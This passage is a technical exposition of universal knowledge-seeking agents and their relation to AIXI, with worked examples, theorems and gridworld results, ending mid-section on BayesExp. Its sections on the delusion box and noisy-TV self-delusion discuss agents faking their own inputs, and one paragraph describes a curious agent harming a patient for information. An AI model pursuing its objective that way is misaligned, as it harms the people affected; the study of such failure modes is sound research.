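An observation the agent was sure of rules out none of its hypotheses. The agent learns most when its expectations fail, so Ring and Orseau describe it as in many ways the opposite of the prediction seeker. With AIXI's prior, the agent in effect looks for experiences whose shortest explanation is as long as possible. The shortest program consistent with a history contributes a large part of $\xi(h)$, so a history with a probability of $2^{-500}$ takes a program of roughly 500 bits to reproduce.

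This works as intended if the world is deterministic, meaning that the world's program and the agent's actions together settle every observation. If the agent can't predict something in such a world, the only reason is that it doesn't know which world it is in. (In a world with real randomness, the same agent may watch noise forever.)

### Scoring an experiment

Suppose four deterministic worlds remain, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent can take one more action before the step that counts. The middle columns of the table give the observation each world would return.

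| Action | World 1 (1/2) | World 2 (1/4) | World 3 (1/8) | World 4 (1/8) | Expected $-\rho$ | Expected $-\log_2 \rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | a | b | c | d | −0.344 | 1.75 bits |
| SPLIT | a | b | b | b | −0.5 | 1 bit |
| IDLE | a | a | a | a | −1 | 0 bits |

SORT identifies the world whatever happens. Half the time the surviving weight is 1/2, a quarter of the time it is 1/4, and so on, which gives an expected utility of

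$$-\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18\right) = -\tfrac{22}{64} \approx -0.344.$$

SPLIT always leaves a weight of 1/2, and IDLE leaves everything in place. The agent chooses SORT. In general, since $\rho(hao) = \rho(h)\,\rho(o \mid ha)$, the expected utility of an action just before the step that counts is

$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big(-\rho(hao)\big) = -\rho(h)\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)^2.$$

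The factor $\rho(h)$ is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is the chance that two worlds drawn independently from the agent's current beliefs would return the same observation.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of these agents, calls this the Square agent and sets beside it a Shannon agent, whose utility is $-\log \xi(h)$. The second name refers to Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy. With logarithms to base 2, an action's expected utility is then a constant plus

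$$-\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\log_2 \rho(o \mid ha),$$

which is the entropy of the next observation in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Both agents are entropy-seeking agents, since they prefer actions whose results they consider hard to predict.

In a deterministic world, the entropy of an observation equals the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. The four weights in the example have an entropy of 1.75 bits. After SPLIT, half the time the agent knows which world it is in, and half the time three worlds remain, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Its expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so it has gained 1 bit, which matches the table.

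The Square and Shannon agents rank the three actions in the same order, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds. One experiment divides them into two groups of eight. Another gives the same result in twelve worlds and a unique result in each of the other four, so it has a one-in-four chance of identifying the true world. The Square agent scores the first experiment −0.5 and the second −0.578, so it chooses the first. The Shannon agent scores them 1 bit and 1.31 bits, so it chooses the second. The Shannon agent values every halving of the surviving weight at one bit. The Square agent values the first halving at 0.5 and the next at 0.25, and no result can add more than the weight that still survives.

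Because only one future step counts, either agent will accept steps that teach it nothing in order to reach a good experiment. Suppose the agent in the table has two actions left, and it can use SORT only after spending one of them walking to another room, which teaches it nothing. Using SPLIT twice teaches it no more than using it once, so the agent walks to the other room and then uses SORT.

Both forms need probabilities that add up to one. Those in the universal prior may add up to less, because some programs stop producing output, and an agent that ignores this can mistake the missing probability for something to learn. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action returns 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but each world has a 90% chance of ending before it returns anything.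 The second action returns 0 in both worlds, with a 50% chance of ending without returning anything. Only the first action can tell the worlds apart, but with the raw probabilities it scores 0.432 bits (each result has probability 0.05) and the second scores 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one changes the scores to 1 bit and 0 bits, so the agent chooses correctly.

### Statement 4

Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The argument mirrors the one for the prediction seeker. Suppose that the agent programs the box to output a picture of a beach. Every world that contains a working box returns the same picture, so the observation can't delete any of those worlds. However many pictures the agent sends itself, the surviving weight can't fall below the weight of all the box worlds together, $\rho(Q_B)$.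 The true world $q_b$ is only one of them and weighs less:

$$\rho(q_b) < \rho(Q_B).$$

To get below $\rho(Q_B)$, the agent has to let in observations from the inner environment. If the box worlds have a total weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent can gain at most 20 bits from observations it generates itself, but up to 1,000 from real observations that distinguish the remaining worlds. In the Square form, the same difference is less than a millionth of a unit of utility, but the agent has no other source of utility to weigh against it.

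The qualifier "consistently" is needed because an agent that has never tried the box learns something by using it. A beach that appears on request rules out worlds where no such device exists. The agent may also experiment with how the box works. The argument applies only to programs that hide the inner environment. If the agent programmed the box to swap 0s and 1s, it would lose no information, and its utility function would not penalize doing so indefinitely.

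In the four-action room, TEST tells the two possible rooms apart and scores −0.5, or 1 bit. BOX can display exactly the same switch reading, but it would display it in both rooms, so it scores −1, or 0 bits. Unlike the first three agents, the knowledge seeker prefers TEST to BOX. (The results of WORK and NOISE are random, so the deterministic analysis doesn't cover them.)

Statement 4 concerns the informed agent, which knows the true world but still seeks knowledge because its utility function keeps the original prior $\rho$. It chooses the experiences that would teach the most to an agent starting from that prior. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect similar behaviour from the learning agent, yet their discussion of the four agents states that it avoids constant use of the box. That claim needs a separate result, which Orseau supplied the same year.

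### The optimality theorem

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and a journal version with the same title (Orseau, 2014) restated the result. Strong asymptotic optimality means that the gap between the value of the agent's behavior and the best achievable value in the true world shrinks to zero, not just its average over time. The theorem requires the true world to be deterministic and computable, and the horizon function to belong to a certain class.

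For the Square agent, at least, the prior weight of the surviving worlds can explain why such a result holds. This weight starts at 1 or less and never rises. As in the count of the prediction seeker's mistakes, it also never falls below the weight of the true world, $q^*$, so the total weight that can be lost is limited.

Suppose some plan would delete weight $\varepsilon$ within the agent's horizon if carried out in the true world. The agent doesn't know that $q^*$ is the true world, but it gives $q^*$ a probability of at least $\rho(q^*)$. It therefore expects that plan to delete at least $\rho(q^*)\,\varepsilon$, and it expects at least as much from the plan it prefers.

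What the agent expects to delete and what it does delete can differ, but not by much. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities of the observation sequences its plan might produce, and let $p$ be the probability of the sequence that actually arrives. The expected share of the weight deleted is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1-p^2 \;=\; (1-p)(1+p) \;\le\; 2\,(1-p),$$

and $1-p$ is the share that the agent really deletes. So it always gets at least half of what it expected. Each time a plan worth $\varepsilon$ is available, the agent uses up at least $\rho(q^*)\,\varepsilon/2$ of a budget no larger than 1, and it can do this only finitely often. After that, no plan would delete as much as $\varepsilon$ in the true world. The same reasoning applies to any smaller $\varepsilon$, so the gap closes.

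The number of times may be very large. If the true world has weight $2^{-10}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 205,000 plans. If the weight is $2^{-1000}$, the bound has more than 300 digits.

The budget argument assumes that the agent carries out its plans, and whether it does depends on the horizon. Suppose an envelope gains one more digit of an unknown number at every step, and the agent can open it only once. If the agent always looks ten steps ahead, as it does under Ring and Orseau's moving horizon with $m = 10$, the best plan is to open the envelope ten steps from now, when it will contain more digits. One step later, the best plan is again to wait ten steps, so the agent never opens the envelope. An informed agent with the same horizon would also keep waiting, so more learning would not help. A horizon that ends on a fixed date avoids the problem, because the last chance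 eventually comes.

Even when the theorem applies, it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. If the agent's first experiment destroys the only telescope, the agent is then compared with the best anyone could learn without one. The agent sees no value in falling into a trap it recognizes, because doing so would rule out no further worlds, but it may still fall into a trap it doesn't know about.

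Under these conditions, the theorem covers the learning agent that Statement 4 leaves out. Because a world with a delusion box is still a deterministic program, the agent can't keep using the box to choose its own observations forever while it could still learn something substantial about the inner environment within its horizon.

### Exploring and exploiting

AIXI has no guarantee of this kind. A reward maximizer must divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, and it may never open a door that it wrongly believes leads to a punishment. A knowledge seeker has a reason to open the door as long as it has any doubt about what is behind it. If the doubt is small, it may explore elsewhere first, but as it uses up its other sources of information, opening the door eventually becomes the most informative option left.

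In the interview with MIRI, Orseau puts this as "exploration is exploitation", meaning that the action that best serves the agent's objective is also the one from which it expects to learn most. The agent must still choose the order of its experiments, since one may ruin another. But unlike a reward maximizer, it never has to give up utility to correct a mistaken belief.

### Whether an agent can fake knowledge

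In the same interview, Orseau claims that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". Statement 4 proves this for a universal agent with a deterministic box. An input that the agent wrote itself is the same in every box world, so it rules out none of them.

The proof relies on the agent's unlimited computing power. A real machine may not know what a program will output until the program runs. It could have the box display the next thousand digits of π and be surprised by each one while learning nothing about its surroundings. Whether that counts as faking depends on whether the designers wanted it to learn mathematics. A universal agent would already have worked out the digits and would gain nothing by displaying them.

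*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Ring and Orseau's conclusion also depends on the box being unable to generate random observations, because an agent could otherwise program it to produce inputs that the agent can't predict. Orseau concedes that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and that one could well call this self-delusion. So the claim that nobody can fake knowledge holds for this agent only in deterministic worlds.

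Orseau also suggests, while "not 100% sure", that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. (A constant utility function has it trivially.) An agent could seek knowledge about only a single question, such as what causes a disease. It would also learn nothing about that from a picture it made itself, but one might still call this knowledge-seeking. A stronger counterexample is a robot whose utility is the probability that there is tea in the cup, given everything it has done and observed. If it programs the box to show a full cup, its history includes that action, so it knows where the picture came from and the probability of tea doesn't change.

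This second robot suggests that Orseau's guess is wrong, but to build it, someone would have to define "tea in the cup" for every program that might turn out to be the world. Nothing in a program's code marks which part of it is the cup. Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model is a first step toward such a definition. The knowledge seeker doesn't need one, because its formula $-\rho(h)$ refers only to the weights that the agent already uses for prediction.

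### Suitability for general AI

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implement an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The other three agents seek some inner value that they can secure without the world, whereas this one has to interact with the real environment to get what it seeks. It is the only one of the four that behaves as its design intends. Orseau adds that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it depends on a teacher to define its tasks through rewards, which the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need. He places the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between Solomonoff's method, which predicts without acting, and AIXI, which acts for reward.

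That independence is a drawback for anyone who wants the agent to do a particular task. A knowledge seeker will make tea only while making tea is informative, which it stops being after the first few cups. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, and looks for a way to keep agents built for human purposes from deluding themselves.

The agent also does not favour the knowledge that people find important. In the Shannon form, learning a law of physics that takes 100 bits to write down is worth about 100 bits, while recording the positions of a thousand grains of sand, at 20 bits each, is worth 20,000. The positions are real facts about a deterministic world, and the agent makes no reasoning error in preferring them.

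The more basic objection is that the utility function contains nothing about anyone's interests. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection to a related agent of Schmidhuber's, which looks for simple explanations of what it observes. That agent can find plenty of simple explanations with no humans around, so it need not value people and conversation as a curious person would. The same goes for Orseau's agent. It may well study people closely for a time because they are complicated, but it has no reason to be gentle while it studies them, or to protect them once other things would teach it more. If it thinks a new compound is equally likely to cure a patient or kill them, it gains one bit of information by giving the compound, whether the patient lives or dies.

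## Knowledge-seeking in random worlds

The entropy-seeking agent prefers observations it can't predict. In a deterministic world, this preference leads it to whatever it hasn't yet learned. But in a random world, some observations stay unpredictable however much the agent learns. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the usual example of a television showing static.

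The four-action room contains such a source. NOISE displays one of eight equally likely symbols, so its result has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. TEST and WORK each have two equally likely results, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. BOX has an entropy of 0 bits because the agent specifies the result itself. The Shannon agent therefore chooses NOISE. The Square agent also chooses NOISE, which it scores −0.125, compared with −0.5 for TEST and WORK and −1 for BOX.

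Suppose the agent stays in the room for 100 steps and weights them equally. The first TEST is worth 1 bit and later ones are worth nothing, because the switch doesn't move. NOISE is worth 3 bits every time. Watching NOISE for all 100 steps yields 300 bits, and using one step to look at the switch would lower the total to 298, so the agent never looks. Removing NOISE wouldn't help much, since the agent could then spend every step on WORK only because it can't predict whether it will be paid.

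Orseau conceded that one could call this behaviour self-delusion, although the agent knows that the symbols are random and knows their exact odds. The fault is in the utility function, which gives the same credit for an unpredictable symbol as for an unknown fact.

### Utility from changed beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced that utility function with one that looks at the agent's beliefs. Their agent is KL-KSA, the information-seeking agent. Its hypotheses are environments $\nu$ that may involve chance, with weights $w(\nu \mid h)$ that it updates by Bayes' rule. The entropy of those weights measures how uncertain the agent is about which environment is real:

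$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

The utility of an observation is the amount by which it lowers this entropy:

$$u(hao) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid h)\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid hao)\big).$$

To choose an action, the agent needs the expected value of this quantity. *AIXIjs* derives it in a few lines. Leaving $h$ and $a$ out of the notation, we average the drop in entropy over the observations that the agent considers possible:

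$$\sum_o \xi(o)\Big[\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid o)\log_2 w(\nu \mid o) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)\Big].$$

By Bayes' rule, $\xi(o)\,w(\nu \mid o) = w(\nu)\,\nu(o)$. Substituting this in the first term, and using the fact that each environment's probabilities sum to one in the second, gives

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid o)}{w(\nu)} \;=\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}.$$

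The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\xi$ to $\nu$, written $\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$. It measures how much better $\nu$ predicts the observation than the agent's mixture $\xi$ does when $\nu$ is true. If $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same forecast, the divergence is zero. So the agent looks for actions for which its hypotheses' forecasts differ from their average.

In the room, the two hypotheses are that the switch is up and that it is down. For TEST, each hypothesis gives its own reading a probability of 1 and the mixture gives it ½, so both divergences are $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. For NOISE, both hypotheses and the mixture give every symbol a probability of ⅛, so every logarithm is $\log_2 1 = 0$. The pay signal from WORK and the display from BOX also have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so these actions score zero.

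There is a simple relation between this score and the entropy that the Shannon agent maximizes:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu) + \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

The first term on the right is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in. The second is how much it expects to learn. In a deterministic world the first term is zero, so entropy-seeking works there.

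| Action | Total entropy (bits) | Due to chance | Due to not knowing the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BOX | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TEST | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NOISE | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The information-seeking agent chooses TEST. Once it has seen the switch, all four actions are worth nothing to it, so it is indifferent among them.

This also answers Hibbard's objection that an agent could program its delusion box to produce random observations. Such a box would give the entropy-seeking agent a noise source it could use anywhere. But the random symbols have the same probability in every world that contains the box, so they don't help the information-seeking agent tell those worlds apart.

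### Evidence that doesn't settle the question

In a random world, an experiment rarely rules anything out completely. If TEST reports the switch correctly only three times in four, the first reading gives the agent about 0.19 bits of information and the second adds about 0.14. However many times the agent tests, it can't gain more than 1 bit in total, because its initial uncertainty about the switch is 1 bit.

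Sometimes an observation makes the agent less certain. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a patient has disease A rather than disease B, and orders a test that comes back positive in 10% of A cases and 90% of B cases. A positive result makes the two diseases equally likely. The entropy of the doctor's beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the utility of that result is −0.53. A negative result lowers the entropy to 0.10 bits. Negative results are more likely, and on average the test reduces the entropy by 0.21 bits, so an information-seeking agent would still order it.

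Penalizing a result that corrects a mistaken belief may seem odd. One can instead score each result by the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, which is never negative. The positive test then scores 0.74 bits. Both scores have the same average, so they lead to the same choices.

### When noise counts as information

The information-seeking agent ignores noise only if its hypotheses model noise as random. The room could also be described with sixteen deterministic hypotheses, one for each combination of a switch position and a symbol that NOISE is predetermined to show. Together, these give the same forecasts as the original two hypotheses, but each symbol NOISE shows now rules out seven eighths of them, so watching NOISE gives the agent 3 bits of information. Over many steps, with a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of symbols, the agent would watch NOISE forever,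 like the entropy seeker.

For the information seeker, choosing between the two descriptions means deciding which facts are worth knowing. Orseau and colleagues define their agent for any countable class of environments that may involve chance. They focus on the class of all such computable environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's.

That class also contains worlds in which the symbols only look random, so a universal agent can't be sure at first that NOISE is noise. Suppose it gives 90% probability to the symbols being random and 10% to a star appearing every time. It then expects to learn about 0.26 bits from its first look. If it sees anything but a star, it rules out the second hypothesis, and NOISE again has nothing to teach it. A universal agent has many more patterns to rule out, so it may look for longer. It would be right to do so, since some of those patterns could be real.

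### A limit on what there is to learn

Noise never runs out, but information can. The falls in entropy from one step to the next add up to the total fall from the start, and entropy can't go below zero. So the total information the agent expects to gain over its whole life is at most the entropy of its prior:

$$\text{expected total gain} \;\le\; \mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 from the previous section's example, this limit is 1.75 bits, no matter how long the agent runs or how noisy its world is.

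This is an average over all the worlds in the prior, and the real world may be an unusual one. But the real world, $\mu$, has a share $w(\mu)$ of that average. Let $g_t$ be the information that the agent expects from its action at step $t$. This is never negative, so the other worlds can't offset a large total in $\mu$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t g_t\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

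If the prior has an entropy of 10 bits and gives the real world a weight of one in a thousand, the sum is at most 10,000 bits on average. This limit is loose, but any finite limit makes $g_t$ shrink to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the agent's long-run plans. Consider an agent that counts everything it will ever learn, and let $V^*(h)$ be the information it expects from its best plan after history $h$. If it follows that plan, $V^*(h)$ is the expected sum of all the later $g_t$, and the tail of a finite sum goes to zero. So the agent eventually reaches a point where it expects almost nothing from any plan still open to it. (This assumes that a best plan exists. With the envelope that gains a digit at every step, opening it later is always better, so for an agent with an unlimited horizon no plan is best.)

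### Predicting the results of untaken actions

Orseau and colleagues' main result is that the knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. A reward maximizer isn't guaranteed to do so. If the knowledge-seeking agent eventually expects to learn nothing more, it is therefore because it has learned these consequences, not because it is dogmatic.

The limit on information explains why. Take any plan $\pi$ that the agent could follow from here, and compare the mixture's forecasts for that plan with the forecasts of the real world. If they differ much, following $\pi$ would be informative in the real world. The agent doesn't know which world is real, but it gives $\mu$ a weight of $w(\mu \mid h)$, so it expects to gain at least that share of the information:

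$$w(\mu \mid h)\;\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi \mid h) \;\le\; V^*(h).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero. The divergence must therefore go to zero too, unless the weight of the real world does so instead.

That weight can fall for a while through bad luck, but it almost certainly doesn't vanish. To see why, look at its reciprocal. After one more observation from the real world, the average reciprocal is

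$$\sum_o \mu(o)\,\frac{1}{w(\mu \mid o)} = \sum_o \mu(o)\,\frac{\xi(o)}{w(\mu)\,\mu(o)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

So the reciprocal doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. For example, a world that starts with a weight of one in a thousand has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to one in 100,000.

The divergence limits how wrong the agent's probabilities can be. If the divergence for some plan has fallen to 0.001 bits, the agent's probability for any event under that plan is off by less than two percentage points, whether or not the agent ever carries out the plan.

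Like the theorem for deterministic worlds, the result covers only what is still possible from the agent's present position. The agent can predict well without identifying the real world exactly. *AIXIjs* mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can refute it on Wednesday, but there is always a version with a later date. However, the agent can give all the surviving versions so little weight that they hardly affect its forecasts.

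*AIXIjs* also states a theorem that the information-seeking agent is asymptotically optimal by its own utility function in general environments. The Square and Shannon agents have this guarantee only in deterministic environments.

### Priors with infinite entropy

If the prior's entropy is infinite, the limit doesn't constrain anything. AIXI's universal prior has infinite entropy. It gives a world whose shortest program has $K$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, so the prior's entropy is roughly the sum of $K\,2^{-K}$ over all worlds. That sum is infinite, even though the weights add up to no more than 1.

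A simpler prior shows how a prior's entropy can be infinite. If the worlds are numbered from 2 upwards and world $n$ has a weight proportional to $1/(n(\log n)^2)$, the weights have a finite sum. But each world contributes roughly its weight times $\log n$, or $1/(n\log n)$, to the entropy, and the sum of these contributions is infinite. The universal prior decreases at least as slowly as any computable set of weights, up to a constant factor, so its entropy must also be infinite.

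An agent with this prior and an unlimited horizon may face many plans that offer infinite information. Wasting a year before exploring is worth as much as exploring today, so the value function no longer ranks the agent's options.

One remedy is to limit the horizon. A hundred observations drawn from eight symbols can't carry more than 300 bits, whatever the prior. The agent can also discount later information so that the total stays finite. Another remedy is to change the prior, for example by squaring the weights and rescaling them, which makes the entropy finite. A world that takes 100 more bits to describe than another would then be $2^{200}$ times less likely instead of $2^{100}$. But this agent no longer has the same prior as AIXI, so a difference in their behaviour might not come from their objectives. Limiting the horizon or discounting later information is therefore better for a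 controlled comparison.

If the horizon is limited so that the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, the agent may again wait forever to open the envelope.

### Inescapable traps

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Once the agent is in a trap where nothing more can happen, it can't learn anything else, so entering means giving up all the information it could still have gained outside.

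That price depends on how much is left to learn. Suppose a dark doorway leads to a bottomless pit with a probability of 10%, and otherwise to a new wing of the building that holds 20 bits of information. The rooms on this side still hold 5 bits. Finding out where the doorway leads is itself worth 0.47 bits. If the agent goes through it straight away, it expects

$$0.47 + 0.9 \times (20+5) = 22.97 \text{ bits}.$$

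If it finishes the rooms on this side first, it expects

$$5 + 0.47 + 0.9 \times 20 = 23.47 \text{ bits}.$$

So the agent explores this side first and then takes the risk. It has no other reason to stay out of the pit. If it had learned everything else, it would jump into a pit it knew to be inescapable, as long as it expected to see something new on the way down.

If the pit contained a television showing static, the entropy-seeking agent might choose to be trapped there, because the static would provide more entropy in the long run than any amount of exploration outside.

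### Gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments in which their agent behaved as they expected. Aslanides provided more detailed evidence by using the AIXIjs software to compare the Square, Shannon and information-seeking agents in small mazes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presents the same software and comparison.

Each maze is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, and the agent starts in the top left corner. At every step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. It observes which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and receives a reward. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 75% whenever the agent is on it. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only by standing on it and receiving this reward. One visit without this reward makes a tile four times less likely, relative to the others,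 to be the dispenser.

These agents can't compute their value functions exactly, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action from random simulated futures. Here it runs 600 simulations per decision and looks six steps ahead. The agents differ only in their utility functions.

In the most direct test, Aslanides put a tile that emits random observations next to the starting position. The Square and Shannon agents stayed and watched it. The information-seeking agent explored the rest of the maze as usual.

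The other tests had no special noise tile, and Aslanides ran them with two models of the maze. In the location model, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the dispenser is. It has one hypothesis per tile, so it can learn at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits. In the tile model, the agent knows neither the layout nor the number of dispensers, and has separate beliefs about each tile. The scores below are the percentages of reachable tiles that the agents had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

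| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the location model, all three agents stop exploring purposefully when they find the dispenser, because its first reward leaves them nothing more to learn. After that, the only thing the Square and Shannon agents can't predict is whether the dispenser will give a reward, so they stand on it for the rest of the run. Every action is worth zero to the information-seeking agent, so it breaks ties at random and wanders onto some tiles it hadn't visited.

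Its lead of 11 points with this model is therefore partly accidental. The score counts tiles, and this agent may have visited few of them because it found the answer early. The lead is also only a little over two standard errors, since agents find the dispenser almost immediately in some runs and search most of the maze in others.

The tile model is a better test, because the agent learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds the dispenser. After 100 steps, the information-seeking agent had visited more than 90% of the maze on average, and its lead over the Square agent at the end was more than ten standard errors. In one illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, ignored the reward and kept exploring.

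After visiting every tile, this agent still has something to learn, because it isn't certain how often each tile gives a reward. A coin of unknown bias is similar. If every bias is equally likely, the first flip gives about 0.28 bits of information about the bias, and after a hundred flips the next gives about 0.007. The agent is watching a random process, but it is learning the odds, and it gains less from each observation.

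The gap between the Square and Shannon agents is probably due more to the planner than to their objectives. The tree search requires a value for the largest utility it might encounter. The Square agent's utility can't exceed 0, but the Shannon agent's, $-\log \xi$, has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess one. *AIXIjs* suggests that too low a guess makes the agent pursue extremely unlikely events, while too high a guess makes it plan badly.

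One result remains unexplained. With the location model, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward than the software's version of AIXI, which was trying to maximize it. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so an agent seeking noise would also find reward. But with the same prior and exact planning, no agent should collect more reward on average than the reward maximizer. Aslanides reran the test with more simulations for the reward maximizer and got a similar result, and also thought a bug in the planner was implausible. Whatever the cause, small differences between agents in these mazes are weak evidence about the ideal agents they approximate. The noise-tile result doesn't depend on small differences, and the theory predicts it.

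The information-seeking agent also needs more computation. It recomputes the entropy of its beliefs at each simulated step, so with n explicitly listed hypotheses, its planning time grows as n².

### Other ways to measure curiosity

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs is an older idea than KL-KSA. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. By 2011, researchers had shown that an agent could in principle plan for the largest cumulative information gain instead of just the most informative next step. They worked out the case of worlds with a finite number of states, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. KL-KSA, introduced in 2013, doesn't need that restriction, and its hypotheses can include every computable world.

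Much practical work on curiosity tracks which states an agent visits, because this is easier to compute than a change in beliefs about whole environments. Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, asked which rewards of this kind do not depend on how the states are represented. They proved that the reward for a state must be a strictly concave function of the reciprocal of how often the agent visits it. Two established methods are special cases. One gives a bonus for rarely visited states, and the other tries to make the distribution over visited states as even as possible.

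This narrows the choice of visit-based rewards but doesn't remove the noise problem. Suppose we leave BOX out of the room and count each distinct observation as a state. In the real room, NOISE leads to eight states, WORK to two, and TEST to one because the switch never moves. The most even distribution visits all eleven states equally often, so an agent that aims for it will spend 8/11 (73%) of its time watching NOISE.

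## Adding knowledge-seeking to a reward maximizer

An information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, but it doesn't pursue reward. AIXI does, but it may never learn where most of the reward is. Several researchers have tried to combine the two by giving a reward maximizer an extra reason to explore.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 at every step in a room with a closed door. It assigns a 40% chance that the door leads to a reward of 1 forever and a 60% chance that it leads to 0 forever. If we measure value as average reward, opening the door is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. It learns nothing about the door by staying, so its beliefs never change and it never opens the door. If the door really leads to a reward of 1, the agent misses half of the available reward, even though it predicts its own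 rewards perfectly.

Leike shows how bad a universal prior can be. The construction takes any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and adds a twin for every world. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Each world gives 99% of its weight to its twin. While the agent follows the policy, its observations can't distinguish a world from its twin, so the twin keeps its 99% share. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.01, and AIXI will follow the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. The prior is still universal because every computable world keeps some weight.

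But choosing a better prior doesn't solve the problem. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable world. Orseau refuted this in 2010 for every fixed prior by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

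Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which the agent explores sensibly at first. One button always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of ½ to the second button never paying, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to it starting at step $i$. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At step 0, there is a one-in-four chance that the second button already works, so trying it once is worth

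$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from the safe button.

Now suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever work drops to 1/103. Another attempt is worthwhile only if this chance is above 1/11, so the agent never tries again. Waiting doesn't help, because the chance that the button has started working can approach 1/103 but not exceed it. If the button starts paying at step 150, the agent will keep earning 0.5 when it could earn 1.

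Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", and his proof covers any prior. Suppose that in a world $\mu$, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while a tunnel gives no reward and takes up almost the agent's whole horizon. If the agent kept entering the tunnel forever, its forecasts of its own rewards would become accurate, so it would expect almost no reward each time it entered. But it always assigns $\mu$ at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$, so it expects at least $w(\mu)/2$ from staying out. It must therefore eventually stop entering. A second world is identical up to that point, but its tunnel gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent has the same history in both worlds, so it stays out of the tunnel in the second world too.

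AIXI makes no error of reasoning here, because by its own beliefs it would lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. The failure also depends on how many kinds of world the agent must handle. Leike notes that a Bayesian reward maximizer is strongly asymptotically optimal in worlds with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, if its planning horizon grows over time. Exploring such a world from scratch then takes up a shrinking share of that horizon.

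### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp behaves like AIXI most of the time and like the information-seeking agent in bursts. It has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero. At each decision, it does the following:

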